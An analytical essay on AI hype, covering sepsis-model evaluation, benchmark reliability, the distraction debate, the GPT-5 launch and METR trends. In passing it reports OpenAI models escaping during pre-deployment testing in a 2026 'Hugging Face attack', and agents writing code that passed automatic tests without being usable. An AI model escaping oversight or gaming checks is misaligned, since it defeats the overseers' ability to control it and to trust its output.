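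In a 2018 paper, "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether companies might spread doubt about the dangers of AI to avoid regulation. He compared AI with tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming, where companies had paid for research and publicity that made the dangers seem less certain than they were. Baum thought most doubts about superintelligence were honest at the time, but he expected that to change if regulation began to threaten profits. He thought a campaign of doubt would probably succeed, because the subject is uncertain and a company could easily find sincere sceptics to quote. The company would only need to persuade legislators that experts disagree and that regulation can wait, not prove that AI is safe.

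## Does hype hide the harm that AI already does?

Companies may not need to spread doubt about the dangers of AI if their customers, and even their critics, assume that the products work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, call this the functionality assumption. They argue that overselling hides harm because people who believe a seller's claims don't look for failures. Other critics say that talk of human extinction is also hype, and that it draws attention away from the damage AI is doing now.

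### Products that do not work

Michigan's MIDAS system, which was supposed to detect fraud in unemployment claims, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had two young children and had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him. Someone worried about such a system could reasonably ask whether it flagged black claimants more often than white ones, or whether claimants could get an explanation, but still overlook whether it could detect fraud at all.

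Raji and her co-authors find the same omission in much of the debate about AI. Ethics guidelines warn about malicious use of AI that works and discuss how to win public trust in it. Audits of hiring software usually check the "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. They rarely check whether the software's scores predict who will do the job well. A program that picked candidates at random would tend to pass such an audit. In this example, hype has not made the auditors complacent, but they are worried about the wrong fault.

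To show how often the assumption fails, Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 incidents compiled with journalists' help. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology described as AI, machine learning or data-driven had caused harm by failing. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face. Others had design faults or failed in conditions their makers had not expected. In other cases, the seller had exaggerated or misdescribed what the product did, with AI washing as the extreme case.

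A collection of failures can't show what share of products fail, because it leaves out the ones that worked. The paper's opening claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work" therefore goes somewhat beyond its evidence, though its cases, which all predate ChatGPT, show that failures are numerous and varied.

The paper also applies its argument to loss of control. It calls the fear that AI will work too well "extremely premature", because that fear presupposes that AI works. This view was defensible in 2022, but the Hugging Face attack of 2026 has made it outdated. The reasoning also had a gap, since a system can fail at what its owner wants and still be very good at something else. The paper's advice to check first whether a product does its job holds up better than its forecast about loss of control.

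### A sepsis alarm in numbers

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a simple model that predicts which customers will leave a company.

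Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its information sheet. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model would get 1 and a coin toss would get 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

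The figures below are for the alert setting examined in the study. The totals and the number of missed cases come from the study, and the rest are calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and issued alerts for nearly one patient in five. Staff who responded to every patient's first alert would have had to examine about eight people to find one case. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. That leaves 183 patients whom an alert might have helped, or about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

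We can't tell from these figures how many patients the model harmed. Doctors recognised many cases without an alert, so a missed alert did not always mean a missed diagnosis. The danger is that a nurse takes the absence of an alert as reassurance, or ignores a correct alert after a long run of false ones. The study did not measure how often either happened, and it did not count deaths.

Different definitions of sepsis, rather than invented data, help explain the gap between 0.83 and 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore be credited with spotting patients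 whom doctors had already spotted. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

A later report, University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says the model did no better than a coin toss when tested only on data from before patients had received treatment or tests. HealthITAnalytics gives a figure of about 53% for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the study, suspected that some of the model's data encoded the doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who orders a test for infection is already worried, so a model that uses the order as a clue can look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

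A regulator might have found no false statement here. Epic's published figure for accuracy was correct but of little use to hospitals, which needed to know whether the model would warn them early. A single figure made it easy to assume that it would.

### The 2026 tests of the new version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more elaborate method, combining many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which was better than the original model's at every site and in line with Epic's own figures.

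Staff could still find the alarm burdensome, because few patients develop sepsis. The researchers set the alert level at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan data, about 41 had sepsis, and the model caught about 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or 163 people, so only 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Across the four systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 individual alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

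*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, shows how much a model's reported performance depends on how it is evaluated. The new sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.86 when judged over whole hospital stays, but 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Both figures are correct. A hospital's managers might see 0.86 in a presentation, but a nurse has to decide whether to act on each alert as it arrives.

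In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, four years after the first Michigan study. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new model reduces deaths. The new model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, so 30% of cases at Michigan had no reliable prediction before sepsis set in.

### Right once and right every time

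The language models of 2026 are far more capable than a sepsis score, but an advertised number can mislead buyers in a similar way. Most tests of these models measure the best they can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, aims to measure how dependable they are on easy questions. It has 544 questions, in families of four close variants, that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

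On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers required each model to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of the smaller models did much worse. Most wrong answers involved reading an image, where more time to reason helped less than it did on text.

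An assistant that gets 97% of simple jobs right may still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised. If its errors fall at random, it will get four jobs in a row right 89% of the time, but twenty in a row only 54% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of task, so a user may see a long run of successes and then repeated failures on tasks that look no harder.

The test probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on ordinary questions. At least one of five models had to get each original question wrong in the spring of 2026, and the authors also chose questions on which a failure would look shocking. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the following six months.

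The researchers contrast these lapses with the models' achievements in mathematics. Automatic checking helps explain the difference. When a computer can check every step of a proof, a model may fail a thousand times and succeed once, and only the success counts. Few workplaces have anything like a proof checker. A payroll department needs the right answer every month, and a model's best result is a poor guide to how often it will be right.

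The harm from overselling has therefore changed since Raji's cases. MIDAS failed at its central task, and anyone who checked a sample of its accusations could have discovered this. When a model succeeds 97% of the time, its failures are harder to find, because a buyer who tries it a few times will probably see it succeed and may then stop checking.

### Large benefits, small risks

Psychologists have a possible explanation of why promises could make buyers less careful. People tend to judge that technologies with large benefits have small risks, and the reverse, even though many useful technologies are also dangerous. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed that people base both judgements on an overall good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

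Two experiments tested the idea. In one, people had to answer under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger. In the other, people read about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read that a technology had large benefits then judged its risks to be lower, though they had read nothing new about the risks. Those who read that the risks were high judged the benefits to be lower.

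The original experiment found a correlation of −0.74 between the two judgements, where −1 would mean that they always moved in exact opposition. The size of the effect was uncertain, because the data were compatible with anything from −0.92 to −0.30. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship.

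If AI works the same way, a company can make its product seem safer simply by describing its benefits. A hospital committee that has just heard how many lives an alarm could save may feel less need to ask how many patients the alarm misses.

The big opinion polls on AI don't show whether people who expect more benefit from it also see less danger. In their main questions, Pew and Quinnipiac ask people to weigh the good against the bad in a single answer, which creates an inverse relation whether or not one exists in people's minds. A proper test would be to ask each person about risks and benefits separately, then compare the answers.

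The other available evidence is mixed. The Doomsday articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment lowered readers' opinion of AI, which fits the affect heuristic. Fox's finding that worry grew along with regular use fits it less well, since people who use a product would presumably see its benefits. Years of promises may have kept public concern lower than it would otherwise be, but they have plainly not put people at ease. The heuristic more plausibly explains why an individual buyer skips a particular check.

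### The distraction argument

Critics who say that talk of extinction hides present harms describe a different mechanism. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a recent version of this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead direct attention to harm that has not happened yet.

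His evidence is mainly about timing. He writes that a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document listed proven risks of AI but did not mention the collapse of society. The open letter calling for a six-month pause came in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. By September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating warnings of extinction, and in the same speech she praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. He says that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

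This sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and it gave officials their own reasons to rethink what AI might do. The Act also became law in 2024 with rules for AI in hiring, lending and policing, which address the kinds of harm that talk of extinction had supposedly pushed aside. Kayser-Bril's case would be stronger with an example of a protection that lawmakers dropped because they were thinking about extinction.

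Many others argued in 2023 that talk of future catastrophe distracts from AI's present harms. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said a "ghost story" was hijacking attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a similar warning from a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which said apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, although the committee would not rule out catastrophe. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made much the same argument as the industry's critics, so at least one large AI company saw an advantage in less talk of extinction.

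Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, treat distraction as one of three popular objections that academic work had seldom examined closely. They reconstruct the reasoning without attributing it to any individual, since a critic may accept one part and reject another. Any version of the argument needs at least three claims:

1. The public, lawmakers and funders have limited attention and money to give to AI.
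2. Talk of extinction takes some of that from present harms, and not just from subjects unrelated to AI.
3. The attention and money would do more good if they went to present harms.

Almost everyone accepts the first claim. The third depends on how likely and how bad each danger is, so it can't persuade someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility. That person might accept that warnings of extinction draw attention away from bias in hiring, and still think the warnings are justified. The argument also gives no reason to think the warnings are false, because a true warning can distract people as much as a false one. That leaves the second claim, which is a matter of fact.

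### What 10,800 readers thought

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one split equally between Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

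Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. If the distraction argument is right, people who had read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the groups. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

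| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February, 3,000 people | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June, 4,800 people | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May, 3,000 people | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
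| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though only one of those six is clearly more than chance. The headlines did have an effect. People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but they did not become less worried about present harms. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

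The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The difference was 0.42 points out of ten and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Such a drop would make sense if bias seems minor compared with extinction. The larger June experiment did not replicate it, but the June participants were all American and rated every outcome, whereas those in May rated one statement of each kind. The evidence is against a general distraction effect, but it leaves some room for a small effect on how much present harms seem to matter.

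Ratings may also be too easy a test of whether one risk distracts from another, because someone can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten. Distraction is supposed to happen when people have to choose. The researchers did ask some participants to rank risks and offered some a petition to sign, but their test of distraction uses the ratings. Fabrizio Gilardi concludes in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate need not be "either-or". That seems right for people who read five headlines in 2024, but the experiment doesn't show how someone would respond after reading such headlines every week since.

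### Grants, laws and agendas

Foundations have fixed budgets, so they have to choose what to fund. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, complained in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her own organisation's grants had not shrunk by then. The Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 for five years in 2021, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction became front-page news, Ford gave it $1.33 million for three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also raised its funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms too, from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work of this kind.

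Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the change in public mood. The AI boom was also bringing money to everything connected with AI, and work on present harms might have received still more without the competition. But the figures rule out a sudden loss of funds. People also searched Google for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" more often after the spring of 2023 than in the months before.

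The evidence that hype distracted lawmakers from present harms in 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order that October addressed dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, but also bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Fear of catastrophe may even have helped, by persuading officials to act on AI at all and giving advocates of other measures an order in which to include them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its protections against present harms.

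Hoes and Gilardi's experiment can't show whether warnings distract such institutions, because that can happen without anyone's beliefs changing. A senator may be as troubled by biased lending as ever and still devote the year's only hearing to rogue agents. An editor with one reporter on AI may send her to interview a researcher who has resigned, leaving a story about a faulty benefits system unwritten. To detect this, researchers would have to count hearings, clauses and articles over several years and estimate how many there would have been without the warnings.

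The AI safety summit that Britain held in November 2023 shows how concern about catastrophe can draw attention away from present harms. Three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they did not mean to play down the other harms, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies and governments do their part. But a delegate who thought both kinds of danger equally serious would still have found most of the discussions about risks devoted to catastrophe.

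## Does risk discussion become more grounded when hype deflates?

The organisers of a summit choose its subjects partly by what they expect AI to become. Many critics of hype therefore believe that if people expected less of the technology, they would talk about its dangers more sensibly. The argument has three premises:

1. Hype makes people believe that AI can do more, or will soon do more, than the evidence supports.
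2. These inflated beliefs push talk about risk towards speculation about superhuman machines.
3. When expectations fall, the exaggeration goes and people turn their attention to the real dangers.

Even someone who accepts the first two may doubt the last. A voter who stops expecting superhuman machines may conclude that AI is nothing to worry about, and never consider biased hiring software.

### AI as normal technology

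Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best case for lower expectations in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can keep under control, and that it will change the economy over decades. Normal technologies can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet among them. Their argument doesn't depend on a disappointing product or a market crash, and they assume that AI will become far more capable than it was when they wrote.

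They trace much of the hype to a confusion between better methods and better results in the world. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests legal knowledge, which language models retrieve easily, and is a poor guide to whether a model can prepare a court filing. Even useful methods take time to spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them.

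Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They think it is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. No measurement could settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way. Astronomers responded to YR4 by watching it more closely, so a risk that is speculative in this sense deserves more study.

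They doubt the danger because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it ran a factory. This reasoning covers systems that people are deciding whether to use, but not the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped during the testing that was supposed to come before deployment.

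The essay mainly advises regulators to aim for resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. In email fraud, for example, a request for a persuasive message can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so training models to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals. Spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff work against fraudulent emails whether people or machines write them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research on risks, require companies to report failures and protect whistleblowers. They argue that these measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

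They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful models, bans on models that anyone can download, and other attempts to limit who has the technology. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and training gets cheaper every year. If most applications ran on a few models, one flaw could also expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s. They admit that spreading powerful AI widely might make a superintelligence harder to control, if one appeared. They see no workable compromise between the two policies, and they reject using estimates of the probability of doom to choose between them, because there are no similar past cases or precise models from which to calculate that probability.

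*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who shares its view of the economy but finds the dangers more alarming. It concedes that a criminal can misuse a new ability at once, without waiting for any organisation to adapt. But it argues that restricting the best models gains only a few months before freely available ones catch up, and proposes using that time to protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Governments have done little of this so far, which the paper blames mainly on the American government's difficulty in carrying out ordinary policy.

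That admission weakens the case that lower expectations will improve the discussion. Resilience requires money and laws before anything has gone wrong, and officials who have just concluded that AI was overhyped have less reason to provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to be calm and also to do a great deal of work, but a collapse of hype may calm people without getting them to do the work.

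### Two forecasts from 2024

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considered in May 2024 how a crash in AI shares would affect work on AI safety. He thought a crash could come even if the technology kept improving, because investors were betting on how fast companies would earn money from it. Nvidia's shares had fallen by 60% in 2022. After a crash, he expected the public to see people who had warned about AI as alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and he thought new laws would be harder to pass for some years. He didn't claim this reaction would be rational. If share prices halved, he might add a couple of years to his own forecast of when AI would transform the world, but he would hardly change his view of how much effort the dangers deserved.

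That August, in her Vox newsletter, the journalist Kelsey Piper considered a different trigger, a new generation of expensive models that failed to justify their cost. She pointed out that the basic case for safety work was older than the boom. The case was that a machine that reasoned as well as a person would be valuable enough for somebody to build, and that nobody knows how to supervise a powerful one that acts on its own. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, usually told her that superintelligence was possible by some other method. But Piper thought many people took "AI safety" to mean that superintelligence was a few years away. If it failed to appear, she expected to hear a lot of "it turns out we didn't need AI safety". She thought the better response would be relief at having more time to prepare.

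### A botched launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Sam Altman had said the new model scared him and that using it was like having an adviser with a doctorate in any subject. At launch, the software that chose which version of the model answered each question broke, and OpenAI withdrew older models without warning, including one whose personality many users preferred. Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up some things", as reported in Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*.

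*New Scientist* reported that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport argued that it might be, because companies were now improving models mainly by refining them after the initial training. He thought this could produce better products but not the leaps that executives had promised. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies say 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models.

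GPT-5's name explains some of the disappointment. Benedict Evans (2025), a technology analyst, saw the same steady improvement as in the previous two or three years, and attributed the backlash to the number 5 and to OpenAI's loose talk of superintelligence. Transformer noted that OpenAI had previously reserved whole numbers for much larger models, whereas GPT-5 was a refinement that might once have been called 4.5. This supports the premise that hype inflates beliefs, since people judged the model against a promise and many drew a conclusion about the whole technology when it fell short.

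That conclusion was wrong. The journalist Garrison Lovely showed in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, but judging GPT-4 against much older technology. Some of the tests they cited also left little room for improvement. On a general-knowledge quiz, scores had risen from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, so no later model could make the same jump. On a harder test of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

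To make such comparisons, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gives models programming and research tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimates were nine seconds for GPT-3, about five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The time horizon grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the second increase took five months less. It therefore doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compared with nearly seven months before that. Transformer remarked that GPT-5 fitted the existing trend perfectly.

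In January 2026 METR repeated the measurement with more tasks, including more long ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes and lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 to 3.5 minutes, so the gap between them grew from about 26-fold to 61-fold. GPT-5, which people had taken as a sign that progress was stalling, was a larger advance than METR had first estimated.

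Newport and Marcus were partly right, though. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and office work often doesn't. In August 2025 METR reported that agents often wrote code that passed automatic tests but that programmers couldn't use without further work. Models' measured abilities were growing quickly, while their usefulness to a typical company grew more slowly. A sceptic could reasonably have said in August 2025 that usefulness was growing more slowly, but the claim that AI itself had hit a wall went beyond the evidence, as Altman's promises had.

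### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

Two days after the release, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." *David Sacks is correct*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces his argument. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted that one model would improve itself so fast that it left the others behind. Instead, several companies had models of similar quality and kept overtaking one another. He called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself". *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

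Sacks had a fair point against one scenario. If an AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly in 2025, its owner would probably have pulled ahead, but no company had. He also acknowledged that this could change. But close competition isn't evidence against most other dangers. Five companies with similar models can all sell them to fraudsters, and each can lose control of its own. A few days of disappointment with one product also can't prove anything about what researchers will build later.

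Sacks's post moved on to commerce, rather than to the biased decisions, fraud or faulty medical software we would expect if falling expectations left people's attention on real dangers. He praised competition between American companies, predicted opportunities for start-ups and urged more American firms to release open models. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, summarised the post as four reasons why AI's effect on the economy was fine. The danger Sacks did take seriously was that government and a dominant company might together use AI for censorship. That worry is legitimate, but he held it before GPT-5 and didn't support it with evidence about what AI systems were doing.

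Others did respond to the disappointment as the deflation argument predicts. An opinion piece for Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, urged Congress to treat exaggerated claims about AI like any other statement that can move markets. It added that if OpenAI really was close to AGI, its failure to manage a product launch was even more alarming. Both points are about accountability, and the first applies to any seller of AI.

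Transformer warned that the lasting damage would be a "false sense of security" among people like Sacks. Piper's forecast was accurate about Sacks and Krishnan, since both treated a delay in the most dramatic predictions as a refutation of them. Todd's forecast was not properly tested, because it was about a market crash and AI shares did not crash.

Whether GPT-5 changed anyone's policy is less clear. Lovely observed that soon after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its previously blocked H20 chips to China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed that Washington was badly misreading the release but disputed that it had caused such decisions. His *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* points out that the administration had been pursuing market share for American chips for months. GPT-5, he wrote, was "the latest talking point, but it changes nothing." If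 he is right, the disappointment gave officials a better excuse for a view they already held. The same may be true of many critics of hype who welcomed it.

### Why policy was more exposed than progress

Anton Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, published after the release, argued that a fall in confidence would do little to stop AI from improving but could badly damage efforts to govern it. Leicht expected the leading developers to survive a crash with smaller valuations and somewhat less computing power, because most of the money for the next few years of data centres was already committed and many of the researchers cared more about the mission than the pay.

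Leicht thought that people who advise governments on advanced AI had less protection, because most of them had earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than expected. To keep officials' attention, they had emphasised the most striking test results and the largest investments. This tied their warnings to the hype, even if they had other reasons for the warnings. If share prices fell, officials could check their old notes and conclude that the advisers had been wrong about everything. Leicht thought policies aimed at catastrophe would be the hardest to defend, since they depend most on a belief in rapid progress. He also expected a crash to help populist campaigns against AI.

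He gave advocates the unusual advice to keep quiet during a slump and return when interest revived. He thought it was too late for them to start hedging, because sceptics would quote the hedges as confessions. This may be sound tactics, but an adviser who says nothing while officials believe something false leaves them worse informed, and the silence would make it harder for anyone to check later what the adviser had believed.

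The advocates fared better after GPT-5 than Leicht feared. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a milder successor to the AI safety bill he had vetoed a year earlier, so the disappointment evidently did not make legislation impossible. But this is only one law, and it was well on its way before GPT-5 appeared. A trade association was already lobbying Newsom against it within about a week of the launch. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still found no concrete federal action on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and independent audits, but there had been little before GPT-5 either. Public concern did not collapse, and in Fox's polls it rose.

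Better models then came out, contrary to the talk of a slowdown. The table gives METR's revised estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | Length of task completed half the time | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
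| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing some tasks of about 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that success half the time is a low standard and that the tasks measure programming, not general intelligence. Both objections are correct, but they applied equally to earlier models, so they don't account for the growth in task length.

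On 5 November METR published the results of a longer investigation inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

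None of this shows that the most excited forecasts were right. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared them with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that the models were impressive but handled much shorter tasks in messy real work than METR's trend would suggest, and that the gap had been growing. Setting aside both Altman's promises and the headlines of August 2025 would have given the most accurate view.

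In August 2025 many people went from expecting too much of the next model to expecting too little of the ones after it, so deflation did not remove exaggeration in this case. Expectations fell because a product disappointed people, and nothing in that process made them stop at the level the evidence supported.

### Crying wolf

Sacks's complaint is a version of an older charge that people who warn about AI have repeatedly raised false alarms. At a conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said the public was starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

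Some prominent forecasts about AI have failed. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would do better within five years or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals were still hiring them. These predictions were about what AI would be able to do, which the industry's promoters have also been wrong about, and they are a good reason to distrust confident dates from anyone.

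Failed predictions of catastrophe by a specific date are much harder to find. Critics often mention GPT-2, which OpenAI held back for several months in 2019, but the company's stated worry was fake news and similar abuse, not extinction. The open letter of March 2023 and the statement on extinction two months later gave no date for a disaster. Hinton said in 2023 that machines might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043.

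The charge is fairer against some proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended strict controls for models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, including a commitment by developers to withdraw any model they could not prove trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and it did no great harm. By one unconfirmed account, the protest group StopAI went further and claimed that every model of that size risked causing extinction. Regulation can be a precaution rather than a prediction of disaster, as with laws requiring smoke alarms. But when a threshold turns out to be far too low, people reasonably trust the next one less.

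A safe release should count more against a warning that put the risk high than against one that put it low. Suppose someone says that each new generation of models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through five generations safely is then 0.98^5, or about 90%, so five safe releases are hardly any evidence against the warning. Someone who put the chance at 50% each time would have given only a 3% chance of getting through all five, and ought to admit a mistake. Sceptics who say that nothing has happened are therefore right to dismiss the second person but not the first.

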